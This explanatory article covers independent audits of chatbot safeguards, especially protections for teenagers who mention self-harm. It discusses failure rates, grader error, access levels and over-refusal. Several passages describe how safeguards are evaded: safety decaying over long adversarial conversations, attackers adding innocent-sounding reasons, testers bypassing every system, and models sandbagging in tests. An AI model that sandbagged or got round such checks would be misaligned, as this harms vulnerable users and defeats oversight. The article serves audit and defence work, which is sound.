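# Independent audits of generative AI safeguards and the public reporting of findings and repairs

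## What is audited, and what makes an audit independent

Companies that offer generative AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, build in safeguards to stop the products from producing or assisting harm. In an independent audit, a body outside the company examines those safeguards, or the company's claims about them, against stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. The practice comes from older industries, and the AI industry has been slow to adopt it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' own claims. The *Second key update* (2025), a notice on the International AI Safety Report from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that twelve companies published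 safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. People outside those companies find the commitments difficult to verify.

### The layers of safeguards

A consumer chatbot usually relies on more than one safeguard. The innermost is the model's own behaviour. During training, developers reward appropriate answers so that the model learns to decline some requests and handle others with care. They can also add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. Anthropic uses both methods to shape how its chatbot, Claude, answers people who mention suicide. Training can make a model so lax that it gives harmful help, or so strict that it refuses legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal.

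The next layer is filters. These are usually separate AI models, called classifiers or monitors, that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) describes the sequence for an image generator. A language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A monitor then examines the text and any uploaded picture and can block generation. The same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. Automated systems and human reviewers later monitor accounts for repeated attempts at biological misuse, and the company suspends some offenders. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to draw out forbidden images. The main image model produced a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the filters blocked a further 21.9%, and 1.09% of the prompts ended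 in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. Testing the image model without its filters would have given a much higher rate of unsafe images.

Some layers depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the hours its owner is active and the owner's stated age. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the more protective version of the product, and an adult mistakenly given that version can restore full access with a selfie. Anthropic instead requires Claude's users to be adults and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

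A crisis protocol governs what happens when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. On Claude's consumer site, a classifier looks for such moments and triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic tells users that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. The distinction matters to an auditor because either the model's answer or the banner can fail while the other works. Parental alerts also involve people outside the conversation.

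### A running example: teenagers who mention self-harm

The protection that a chatbot offers a teenage user who mentions self-harm uses nearly all of these layers and will serve as an example throughout. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a documented version.

The product first has to identify the user as a teenager. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users are automatically moved into a teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. The model then has to detect danger and respond safely, which is difficult because the risk often becomes clear only over several messages. A separate system scans for prompts that indicate serious self-harm concerns. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a small team of trained reviewers checks what this system detects for signs of acute distress. If they find any, a parent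 is notified by text message, email or push alert, though OpenAI warns that "No system is perfect". Notifications work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can unlink them at any time, but the parent is told if the teenager does so.

A fault early in this chain can disable everything after it. If the age system classifies a sixteen-year-old as an adult, the teen protections never start. A teenager with no linked parent may get a good answer from the model, but nobody at home gets an alert. An auditor who reports on "the self-harm safeguard" therefore has to state which of these steps the audit covered.

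### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a claim. In the example, the claim might be that the chatbot responds safely to a teenager in acute distress and that a linked parent receives an alert. Criteria turn the claim into conditions that someone can check. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. These requirements have to exist before the audit begins and may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy.

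Good criteria are hard to write. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from an accountancy body, says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, add that criteria must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion on the evidence available. Company principles rarely meet that test. One of OpenAI's four commitments for users under 18 is to "Treat teens like teens", and two careful auditors could disagree about whether a given reply does so. A usable criterion would be narrower. It could require, for example, that the chatbot give no method of self-harm in a defined set of conversations, or that a reviewer look at each flagged conversation within a fixed time.

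The auditor next gathers evidence, which for this safeguard could include test conversations, alert logs and interviews with reviewers. The audit opinion is the formal conclusion, which may be positive, positive with comments or negative. An auditor who lacks the evidence may give none. Findings are the specific faults behind the opinion. ICAEW's list of the elements of the accountants' model ends with a written report. For a safeguard that protects people every day, two further steps matter as much: remediation, which is the repair of a finding, and a retest, which repeats the original test by a comparable method on a scale large enough to show a change. Until the retest succeeds, the fix the company has announced remains unverified.

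Several related activities produce useful evidence but are not audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, useful mainly for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model beat its predecessor in all six categories of a benchmark on under-18 safety, including self-harm. OpenAI built these tests from unusually difficult cases and cautions against reading the scores as failure rates in ordinary use. The scores also cover only the model's behaviour, so they don't measure how often an alert reaches a parent. Scoring higher than last year's model does not establish that the new model meets a given criterion.

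In red teaming, human or automated attackers try to break a system, changing tactics as they learn how the model responds. A single successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a more skilled attacker might find weaknesses the team missed, so a failed search proves little. An auditor can use the results, but a red team does not normally have to judge the safeguard as a whole.

Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement that an object fulfils the requirements. It is narrower than an audit in one respect, because an audit can also find that the requirements are not met. Internal audit is a standing function inside an organisation. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe internal auditors as reporting directly to the board and say they should have unrestricted access to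 internal information. That gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check, but none from the company, even if the company hires an outside firm as its internal auditor. Their reports are for the board, and the public does not ordinarily see them.

### First, second and third parties

Much of the argument about independence depends on the terms "first party", "second party" and "third party", which different fields define differently. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the organisation that provides the product carries out a first-party assessment. A second party, such as a consumer group or a school that might buy a chatbot, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. NIST, the US standards institute,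 treats government as a fourth role.

Writers on AI policy often classify audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "first-party" for audits within the developer's own organisation, "second-party" for audits by its contractors, including the large accounting firms, and "third-party" for audits by organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. This scheme and the ISO/IEC one can classify the same auditor differently. A consumer group that tests a chatbot through ordinary accounts is a second party under the ISO/IEC scheme but a third party under the contractual one. An accounting firm hired by the chatbot company is a second party under the contractual scheme, but ISO/IEC could class it as a third party if the company does not control its work. A company's announcement of a "third-party audit" therefore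 means little unless the reader knows which definition the company is using.

Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it either has no contract with the company or is paid by the company under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers who let outsiders see non-public information typically do so through individually negotiated contracts. Requiring auditors to have no contract would therefore leave mostly those who see only what any customer sees. Lam and colleagues do not consider tests without adequate access to be audits, although they value them for exposing flaws. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) puts more weight on auditors without contracts, including academics, journalists and civil society groups, and warns that conflicts of interest can compromise audits of algorithms as they have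 compromised audits elsewhere.

An auditor free of a company's control may still not be impartial. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. A campaigning group may be fully independent of a chatbot company but hope to find it at fault, while a commercial auditor that takes no orders from the company may hope to be hired again next year.

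### Procedure, practice and effect

An auditor can ask whether the company has a procedure, whether its staff and systems follow it, and whether the safeguard works. The answers are easy to confuse, and a company can do well on the first two questions without the auditor testing the third.

Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm describes how the company trains Claude to respond to distress, how automated systems detect it, and where the crisis banner sends people. It does not give a failure rate, meaning the share of test conversations in which the safeguard let harmful output through. An auditor could confirm every sentence of this procedure without learning how often a person in crisis gets a bad answer.

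Anthropic has separately published such figures from its own tests of models it released in late 2025. On single messages that showed clear risk, three models responded appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer conversations, the rate fell to 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company had the models continue real conversations, some of which older versions had already handled badly, the rates were 91% and 73%. These figures do not describe the product today, because newer models have replaced these and the company ran the tests without Claude's usual system prompt. They still show how much the answer to the third question depends on the test, since an audit of single messages alone would have missed most of the problem.

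Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company does the testing and the auditor examines the quality of its evidence. They base their own procedure on indirect verification, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification of safeguards has a further problem because the auditor tends to inherit the company's choice of what to test. If the company had tried only single messages, the auditor could have honestly confirmed the 99% figure.

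The teenage self-harm example shows why good records are not enough. An auditor could check that OpenAI follows its procedure by sampling the conversations its system flagged and confirming that a reviewer examined each one and that the alerts went out. Even if everything is in order, that sample cannot reveal the teenagers whose messages the detector missed, because their conversations never reach the reviewers. To find out how many such cases there are, the auditor has to run test conversations from teen accounts with linked parents through the whole process, or search conversations that the system did not flag.

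Cost, however, favours audits of governance over audits of the model's behaviour. Gomez and colleagues, comparing kinds of internal audit, rate governance reviews as cheap, slow to go out of date and unlikely to disrupt the company's release schedule. Audits of behaviour give the most direct evidence about the model, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Outside auditors face much the same costs, so a company that wants an inexpensive audit has reason to choose one that covers only procedure.

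### What publication is supposed to achieve

Advocates of public audit reports expect them to speed up repairs and give people better grounds for trust. Lam and colleagues point out that the results and methods of most algorithm audits go unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and argue that this secrecy gives companies little incentive to change. A published finding exposes the company to pressure from customers, journalists and regulators. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give outsiders "justified confidence", and propose graded assurance levels to show how far people can rely on a given audit. They treat safer products and more confident adoption as separate aims that often, but not always, call for the same practices.

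An auditor can report a fault privately and the company can fix it without parents learning anything more about the product. An audit can also build trust without leading to any repairs. For example, a favourable opinion on OpenAI's alert procedure might reassure parents who take it as proof that the alerts work. Auditors call this the expectations gap: the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor set out to check. The gap can widen with time because companies change their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

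An accurate audit report may make people's trust better founded by lowering it. A parent who learns from the report that an alert system is weak, and decides not to rely on that system, benefits from publication even if the company never makes repairs.

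## How a safeguard is tested and what a failure rate shows

Whoever tests a safeguard decides what counts as harm, how the simulated users behave and how to grade the replies, and any of these choices can change the failure rate.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) is the closest thing to a shared procedure, and it has five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants outsiders to gather the evidence or check the developer's. It wrote the steps with deliberate misuse in mind, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, but a test of the self-harm safeguard can follow the same order, even though a teenager in distress is not an attacker.

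### Defining the harm

The institute's first step is to turn a policy into a requirement, so "users may not do this" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing this". In the teenager example, an auditor could count a reply as a failure if it supplies a method of self-harm, encourages self-harm or fails to address clear signs of danger. Most people would recognise a method, but to judge whether a reply failed to address signs of danger, the auditor needs a standard for what a good reply would do.

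In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, and a five-level scale for replies. The scale runs from not acknowledging distress to putting the user's safety ahead of the task. Two of the workers independently chose the level they would expect in each scenario, once with the warning signs gathered in one message and once with the signs spread over several. The researchers used these levels as the standard, taking the lower one in the three of 18 cases where the workers disagreed. The choice of standard had a large effect on the results. When the signs were spread out, one model suggested support, at least gently, in 71% of conversations but met the workers' standard in only 3%.

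Sometimes there is no agreed standard for judging a safeguard. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user disclose suicidal thoughts and then turn down every suggestion of outside help. They counted how many times the user refused before each chatbot stopped recommending help. The averages ranged from almost zero to almost ten, and the script allowed at most ten refusals. The researchers say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, so an auditor would have to choose and defend a threshold before turning these counts into a failure rate.

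### Writing the conversations

Next, the auditor needs prompts and conversations that represent the ways the harm could arise. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assign this work to experts on the particular threat. For the teenage example, these would be clinicians and others who know how young people talk about self-harm.

The simulated users should differ too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in age, gender, ethnicity, suicide risk (from none to immediate) and how openly the person disclosed that risk. Profiles with no risk show whether a chatbot treats everyone as an emergency.

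A tester can script the user's messages or have another AI model play the user. Peart and colleagues used a script, so every chatbot received the same words and the comparison was fair. But a scripted user cannot respond to what the chatbot writes, so a chatbot that asked how the user was feeling got an answer about the task instead. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an AI model plays the user for 20 turns and can react to the chatbot. This is closer to a real conversation, but each chatbot faces a slightly different test, and the result may depend on which model plays the user. The test that used ten clinical profiles reduced that dependence by rotating three different models through the role.

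In the running example, the auditor might write 30 scenarios of a teenager in distress and run each one ten times, because chatbots can answer the same message differently. That gives 300 test conversations. A separate set would cover ordinary teenage requests that sound alarming, such as help with an essay on a novel in which a character dies by suicide.

### Fixing the version and the layers

A test result applies to the version and settings that were tested. Peart and colleagues and Nepal and colleagues both tested models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model, and neither team used a system prompt. Their results therefore describe the models without the instructions, filters and alerts that a company may add in its app. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report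 from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report safeguard performance for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different protections in different places. To test the teen version of a chatbot, an auditor has to use teen accounts in the consumer app and record the date, the settings and any version the company discloses.

Some layers are easier to test separately. Clymer and colleagues give account bans as an example. If the system kept banning the testers, they would have little time left to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the system therefore notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score, but doesn't ban them. A second team measures how hard it is to get around a ban.

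The auditor of the teenage safeguard could likewise test the age system, the danger detector and the human reviewers separately, but would then have to combine the results. Suppose the age system correctly places 90% of teenagers in the teen version, the detector catches 90% of those in danger, and the reviewers forward 90% of the cases they see. The company could truthfully advertise 90% for every step, but if the errors are unrelated, only about 73% of the teenagers in danger would trigger an alert, even if all of them had a linked parent.

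### Reporting failures and over-refusals together

A chatbot that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero, so *Towards a Common Standard* asks developers to publish false-positive rates on benign prompts alongside the results on harmful ones. In the teenage example, a reader needs to know how many of the 300 conversations about distress the chatbot handled wrongly and how many ordinary requests it refused or treated as a crisis. If the auditor combined the two counts into one score, a company could improve the score by making the product more restrictive.

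Readers also need the actual rates, because a percentage improvement without a baseline shows the direction of change but not the remaining failure rate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but gives no starting rate. That could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave one conversation in ten unsafe, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly reports 65–80% fewer responses that fall short of the company's desired behaviour.

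### What a clean result allows

If the chatbot never supplies a method of self-harm in the auditor's 300 conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean conversations would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.1%.

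The word "independent" matters here because the auditor's 300 conversations come from only 30 scenarios. If a chatbot handles a given scenario the same way every time, the ten repeats add almost nothing. The auditor in effect has 30 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. The same caution applies to published work with large totals. Peart and colleagues ran more than 7,400 conversations, which gives precise estimates for their nine scenarios but much weaker evidence about scenarios they did not write. A summary should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of conversations. European rules for audits of large online platforms already require auditors to justify their sample size and sampling technique, as Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?*

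### When the grader is wrong

Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of conversations, so most use an AI model as the grader. It makes two kinds of mistake, missing some harmful replies and flagging some harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it clears. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows how these two figures affect the raw result. Applied to failures, the relationship is:

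observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the auditor expands the test to 1,000 conversations and the grader marks 80 of them, or 8%, as failures. The grader catches 90% of harmful replies and clears 95% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The counts behind it look like this:

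| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Harmless conversations | 48 | 917 | 965 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flagged conversations are false alarms, even though the grader is correct about 95% of the time. Harmless conversations are so much more common than real failures that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real failures do.

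The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates of the grader's error rates, which come from a sample that people labelled. If people labelled 200 harmless conversations and the grader cleared 95% of them, its true specificity could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. The corrected failure rate would then range from zero to nearly 6%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, sensibly gives the uncorrected figures as the main result and uses the corrected ones to show how much grader error could matter.

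Recent evidence on AI graders is mixed, and much of the difference seems to come from the kind of output being graded. Nepal and colleagues found that an AI grader and a human agreed on 90.9% of judgments about replies to suicidal users, although the researchers kept only the questions on which agreement was substantial. Peart and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But a single researcher checked only 80 replies, and Anthropic made both the grader and the two models that scored best. The check makes a serious error less likely but is too small to rule out some bias towards Anthropic's models.

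Automated graders do much worse on outputs produced by attacks. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless outputs, four automated graders did only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only outputs that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals. The result is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary conversations and gives no general rate of missed harm, but it shows that a flag raised during an attack can be poor evidence that the attack worked. Adding more graders did not reliably fix this, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

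An auditor needs to measure the grader's accuracy on the kind of conversation being tested, because accuracy on single, obvious requests may not hold for a teenager's indirect remarks.

### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

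In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured such a decline in three models that anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The models' first replies were safe 85–100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. By the eleventh message after the opening request, counting both sides, the range was 38–61%, and by the hundred-and-first it was 15–44%. The decline continued even in stretches where the user's messages became less openly harmful, so the researchers suspected that the models were building on their own earlier concessions. They used only two harmful requests and one automated grader, with no human check. Given the evidence on graders under attack, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

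The experiment by Peart and colleagues is closer to the running example, because most teenagers who mention self-harm are not trying to defeat a safeguard. Their simulated user asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentioned five warning signs in passing. All five came in the 21st message in one version and were spread across the conversation in the other. Four of the six models met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. The other two models' rates fell from 68–97% to 59–87%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two versions.

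Both versions had the same number of turns, so length alone cannot explain why the models responded less strongly when the same information arrived in pieces. An auditor who wrote only explicit messages could give a chatbot a high score without learning how it responds to a teenager who mentions poor sleep while asking about homework one day and missed meals the next. The experiment may understate the problem, since real conversations can run to thousands of turns. But a company's own app may have protections that the bare models lacked.

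### Repeated attempts and determined attackers

A low failure rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of at least one failure for a persistent user. If a safeguard fails 2% of the time and a teenager asks for a method of self-harm in 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even a 1% failure rate, which the 300 conversations without a failure could not rule out, would give a chance of about 40%.

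Real attempts are seldom independent, so the auditor should run sequences of attempts as well as calculating from single ones. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds may be lower than calculated if a filter that blocks one wording also blocks similar ones, or higher if the person learns from each refusal. Repetition also makes a false "success" more likely. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in attacks that generate many candidate answers and count as successful if the grader flags any of them.

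A fixed set of prompts is even less informative about someone determined to get through. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which compares a mental health chatbot called Ash with general-purpose models, found that adding a short, innocent-sounding reason to the request generally increased harmful answers. A skilled attacker will try many such changes and keep what works. Clymer and colleagues therefore have testers work through a set of harmful requests and plot how many they fulfil as they spend more time. The testers should be at least as capable and well resourced as the people the safeguard is meant to stop. For deliberate misuse, this curve is more useful than a percentage because it can show whether getting around the safeguard takes longer than the help is worth.

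The curve still depends on who did the testing and which methods they used at the time. *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, in CIR Magazine, reports that the UK institute's testers bypassed every system they examined, although finding a general method took them longer than before.

### How often real users meet the harm

Test conversations involve danger far more often than ordinary use does, so a 3.5% failure rate among conversations about distress does not mean that 3.5% of users receive a harmful reply. Peart and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1,500 of every million users, and if the chatbot failed 3.5% of them, about 50 would get a harmful reply that week. This calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the auditor's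 scenarios, which a test with invented users cannot establish.

This rarity also makes false alarms important. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, it would raise almost 10,000 false alarms per million users, against at most 1,500 correct ones. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms before a parent hears about them, but the review takes time.

To learn how often harm occurs, an auditor has to examine a random sample of real conversations. Sekwenz and colleagues, writing about online platforms, note that researchers more often use whatever data is easiest to obtain, and that samples taken after moderation leave out what the platform has already removed. Even a large random sample contains few examples of a rare harm. If signs of suicidal planning appeared in 0.15% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 15 such cases. An auditor would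 probably also need a targeted search and access to private conversations, which few outsiders have.

### Retests and later updates

Suppose the auditor finds a 10% failure rate, and the company makes a repair that cuts the true rate to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 435 conversations in each round. With only 100 in each round, the chance falls to about 27%, so the result would usually be inconclusive even though the repair worked. Lower failure rates require much larger tests. For the same 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, the auditor needs about 2,300 conversations in each round.

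The two rounds also have to be comparable. A different grader or an easier set of scenarios could make a safeguard look better when it hasn't improved. Reusing exactly the same conversations could also mislead, because the company may have repaired only the examples it was shown. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. Suppose 20 of 400 test conversations change from safe to unsafe after an update and another 20 change the other way. The failure rate stays the same, but the drift is 10%, and the auditor knows which 40 conversations to read. The measure misses changes within a type of outcome, such as a referral that becomes colder or less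 specific.

A newer version of a chatbot may behave differently from the old one. Nepal and colleagues compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals from the user. Nearly all the chatbots' first replies still recommended help, so a test of only first replies would have missed the change. The results are evidence that behaviour changed, but they don't prove that the newer versions are less safe, because nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

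Companies can also change a product without announcing a new version. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 API connections to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They tracked the probabilities the models gave to a single word or word fragment, since a lasting shift suggests something behind the connection has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. Two providers replied that they could not share details. The method cannot show whether a change affected safety, but an auditor could use it to decide when to repeat the test.

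*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked for public information connecting a company's safety tests to the product people use. None of the nine model providers it examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one the company had evaluated. Seven of the nine also ran consumer chatbots, and none of the seven disclosed the exact dated version of the model its chatbot used. DeepSeek kept one model name on its API through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even an exact model name would not reveal a change to a filter or system prompt, and either change could alter how a chatbot responds to a teenager in distress.

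Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that a model is the same version they tested. An auditor of a consumer chatbot usually has no such code to check, but can date the result, keep the original conversations and rerun them on a schedule. The company can help keep its published failure rate meaningful by agreeing to report changes to the model, filters and system prompt between those runs.

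## Proposals for access, independence and payment

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but only the company can switch off a filter for an auditor, hand over its alert logs or say what it changed between two tests. Proposals for independent audits therefore deal largely with how much access and information a company should provide, and who should choose and pay the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

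Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, which defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favourable. For example, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The plan's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the company opens up | Estimated cost |
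|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters the auditor can switch off; an overview of the safeguards; a little internal information about the system | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Control over all the safeguards; samples of logs; records of incidents and decisions; interviews with staff in several departments | About $1 million or more |
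| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice; full access for several separate audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company says about itself. The audit can expose basic failures in a safeguard, or glaring gaps between a policy and the documents that should support it, but it would miss staff ignoring a well-documented procedure. At AAL-2, the auditor works mainly from direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one the public uses. That should catch carelessness and the selective reporting of good results. The auditor must still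 assume that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

At AAL-3, the auditor can investigate anything, which should reveal most concealment. Auditors at AAL-4 would borrow methods used to verify arms control treaties to catch even a well-funded company trying to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two higher levels possibly achievable in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from a larger audit market.

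### What carries over to content safeguards

The plan covers whole companies and risks as different as cyberattacks, model theft and the facilitation of self-harm. An auditor checking a chatbot's protections for teenagers needs only part of the plan.

Much of the extra work at AAL-3 and AAL-4 concerns computing hardware. Auditors would track the company's use of computing power to find undisclosed training runs. Such runs might matter greatly to a government worried about weapons, but they do not affect whether a parent receives an alert. Staff interviews, incident records, logs and control over the safeguards apply directly to safeguard audits, as does the proposal that an audit opinion should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If the company replaced its self-harm detector, the opinion on parental alerts would be suspended until the auditor had reviewed the new one.

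Some questions about the whole company do affect content safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A company might protect teenagers well in its main app while a version built for a business customer lacks the same filters. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still help a user who splits the request across several. The auditor would also want to know who can raise the detector's threshold for flagging a conversation, and whether anyone else must approve the change.

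For the teenage example, an audit of one product at roughly the depth of AAL-2 seems a sensible goal. Its main weakness is that the company could deliberately deceive the auditor by recognising the auditor's accounts and protecting them better than everyone else's. The auditor can reduce this risk cheaply by repeating some tests through ordinary accounts that the company does not know are the auditor's.

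### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can only use the product as a customer would. This is the right way to measure the failure rate that users face, but it does little to explain why a failure happened. If the auditor poses as a teenager in acute distress and the linked parent account receives no alert, the fault could lie in the age system, the detector or the human review, and each would need a different repair.

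Grey-box access adds some internal information or controls. Logs would show the auditor where the alert failed, and controls let the auditor switch off a safeguard and measure what changes. Suppose a chatbot has one filter that checks requests and another that checks answers, and the auditor sends the same 1,000 harmful requests under four settings:

| Filters switched on | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests |
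|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| Request filter only | 15 |
| Answer filter only | 14 |
| Neither | 200 |

Together the two filters stop 190 harmful answers, but switching off either one alone adds only four or five, because each catches most of what the other would have caught. The auditor therefore has to test them in combination. An auditor who tested them only one at a time might conclude that neither matters much. The last row also shows what could happen if an attacker got past both.

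Writers draw the boundary between kinds of access differently. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 access black-box, although it includes filter switches that ordinary customers don't have.

White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and modify the model, for instance by training it further. This helps most when the model's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. A model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse in a test than it could, and evidence from inside the model can help expose this. Further training can show what the model would do if someone removed its safeguards. In the teenage example, white-box access would probably add less than logs and switches, because the auditor mainly needs to know how the finished product responds to its users.

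In 2024, before the assurance levels existed, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model are less able to find and explain its faults. They called for access to models' internals and to information about how developers had built and tested the models.

Companies have since done part of what was proposed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR also saw an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. In December 2025, METR and seven other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards for such work. But Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available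 information and products.

### Protecting models, conversations and tests

Deep access could let thieves steal a model from an auditor who holds a copy, or let an auditor who works for several competitors carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues propose methods from company mergers, where "clean teams" study confidential records in isolated "clean rooms" and stay out of decisions in which the information would give them a conflict of interest. Auditors could also work at the company's offices or on secure devices that the company monitors, and face penalties for any breach.

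A more ambitious approach uses secure hardware to protect the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. The software organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

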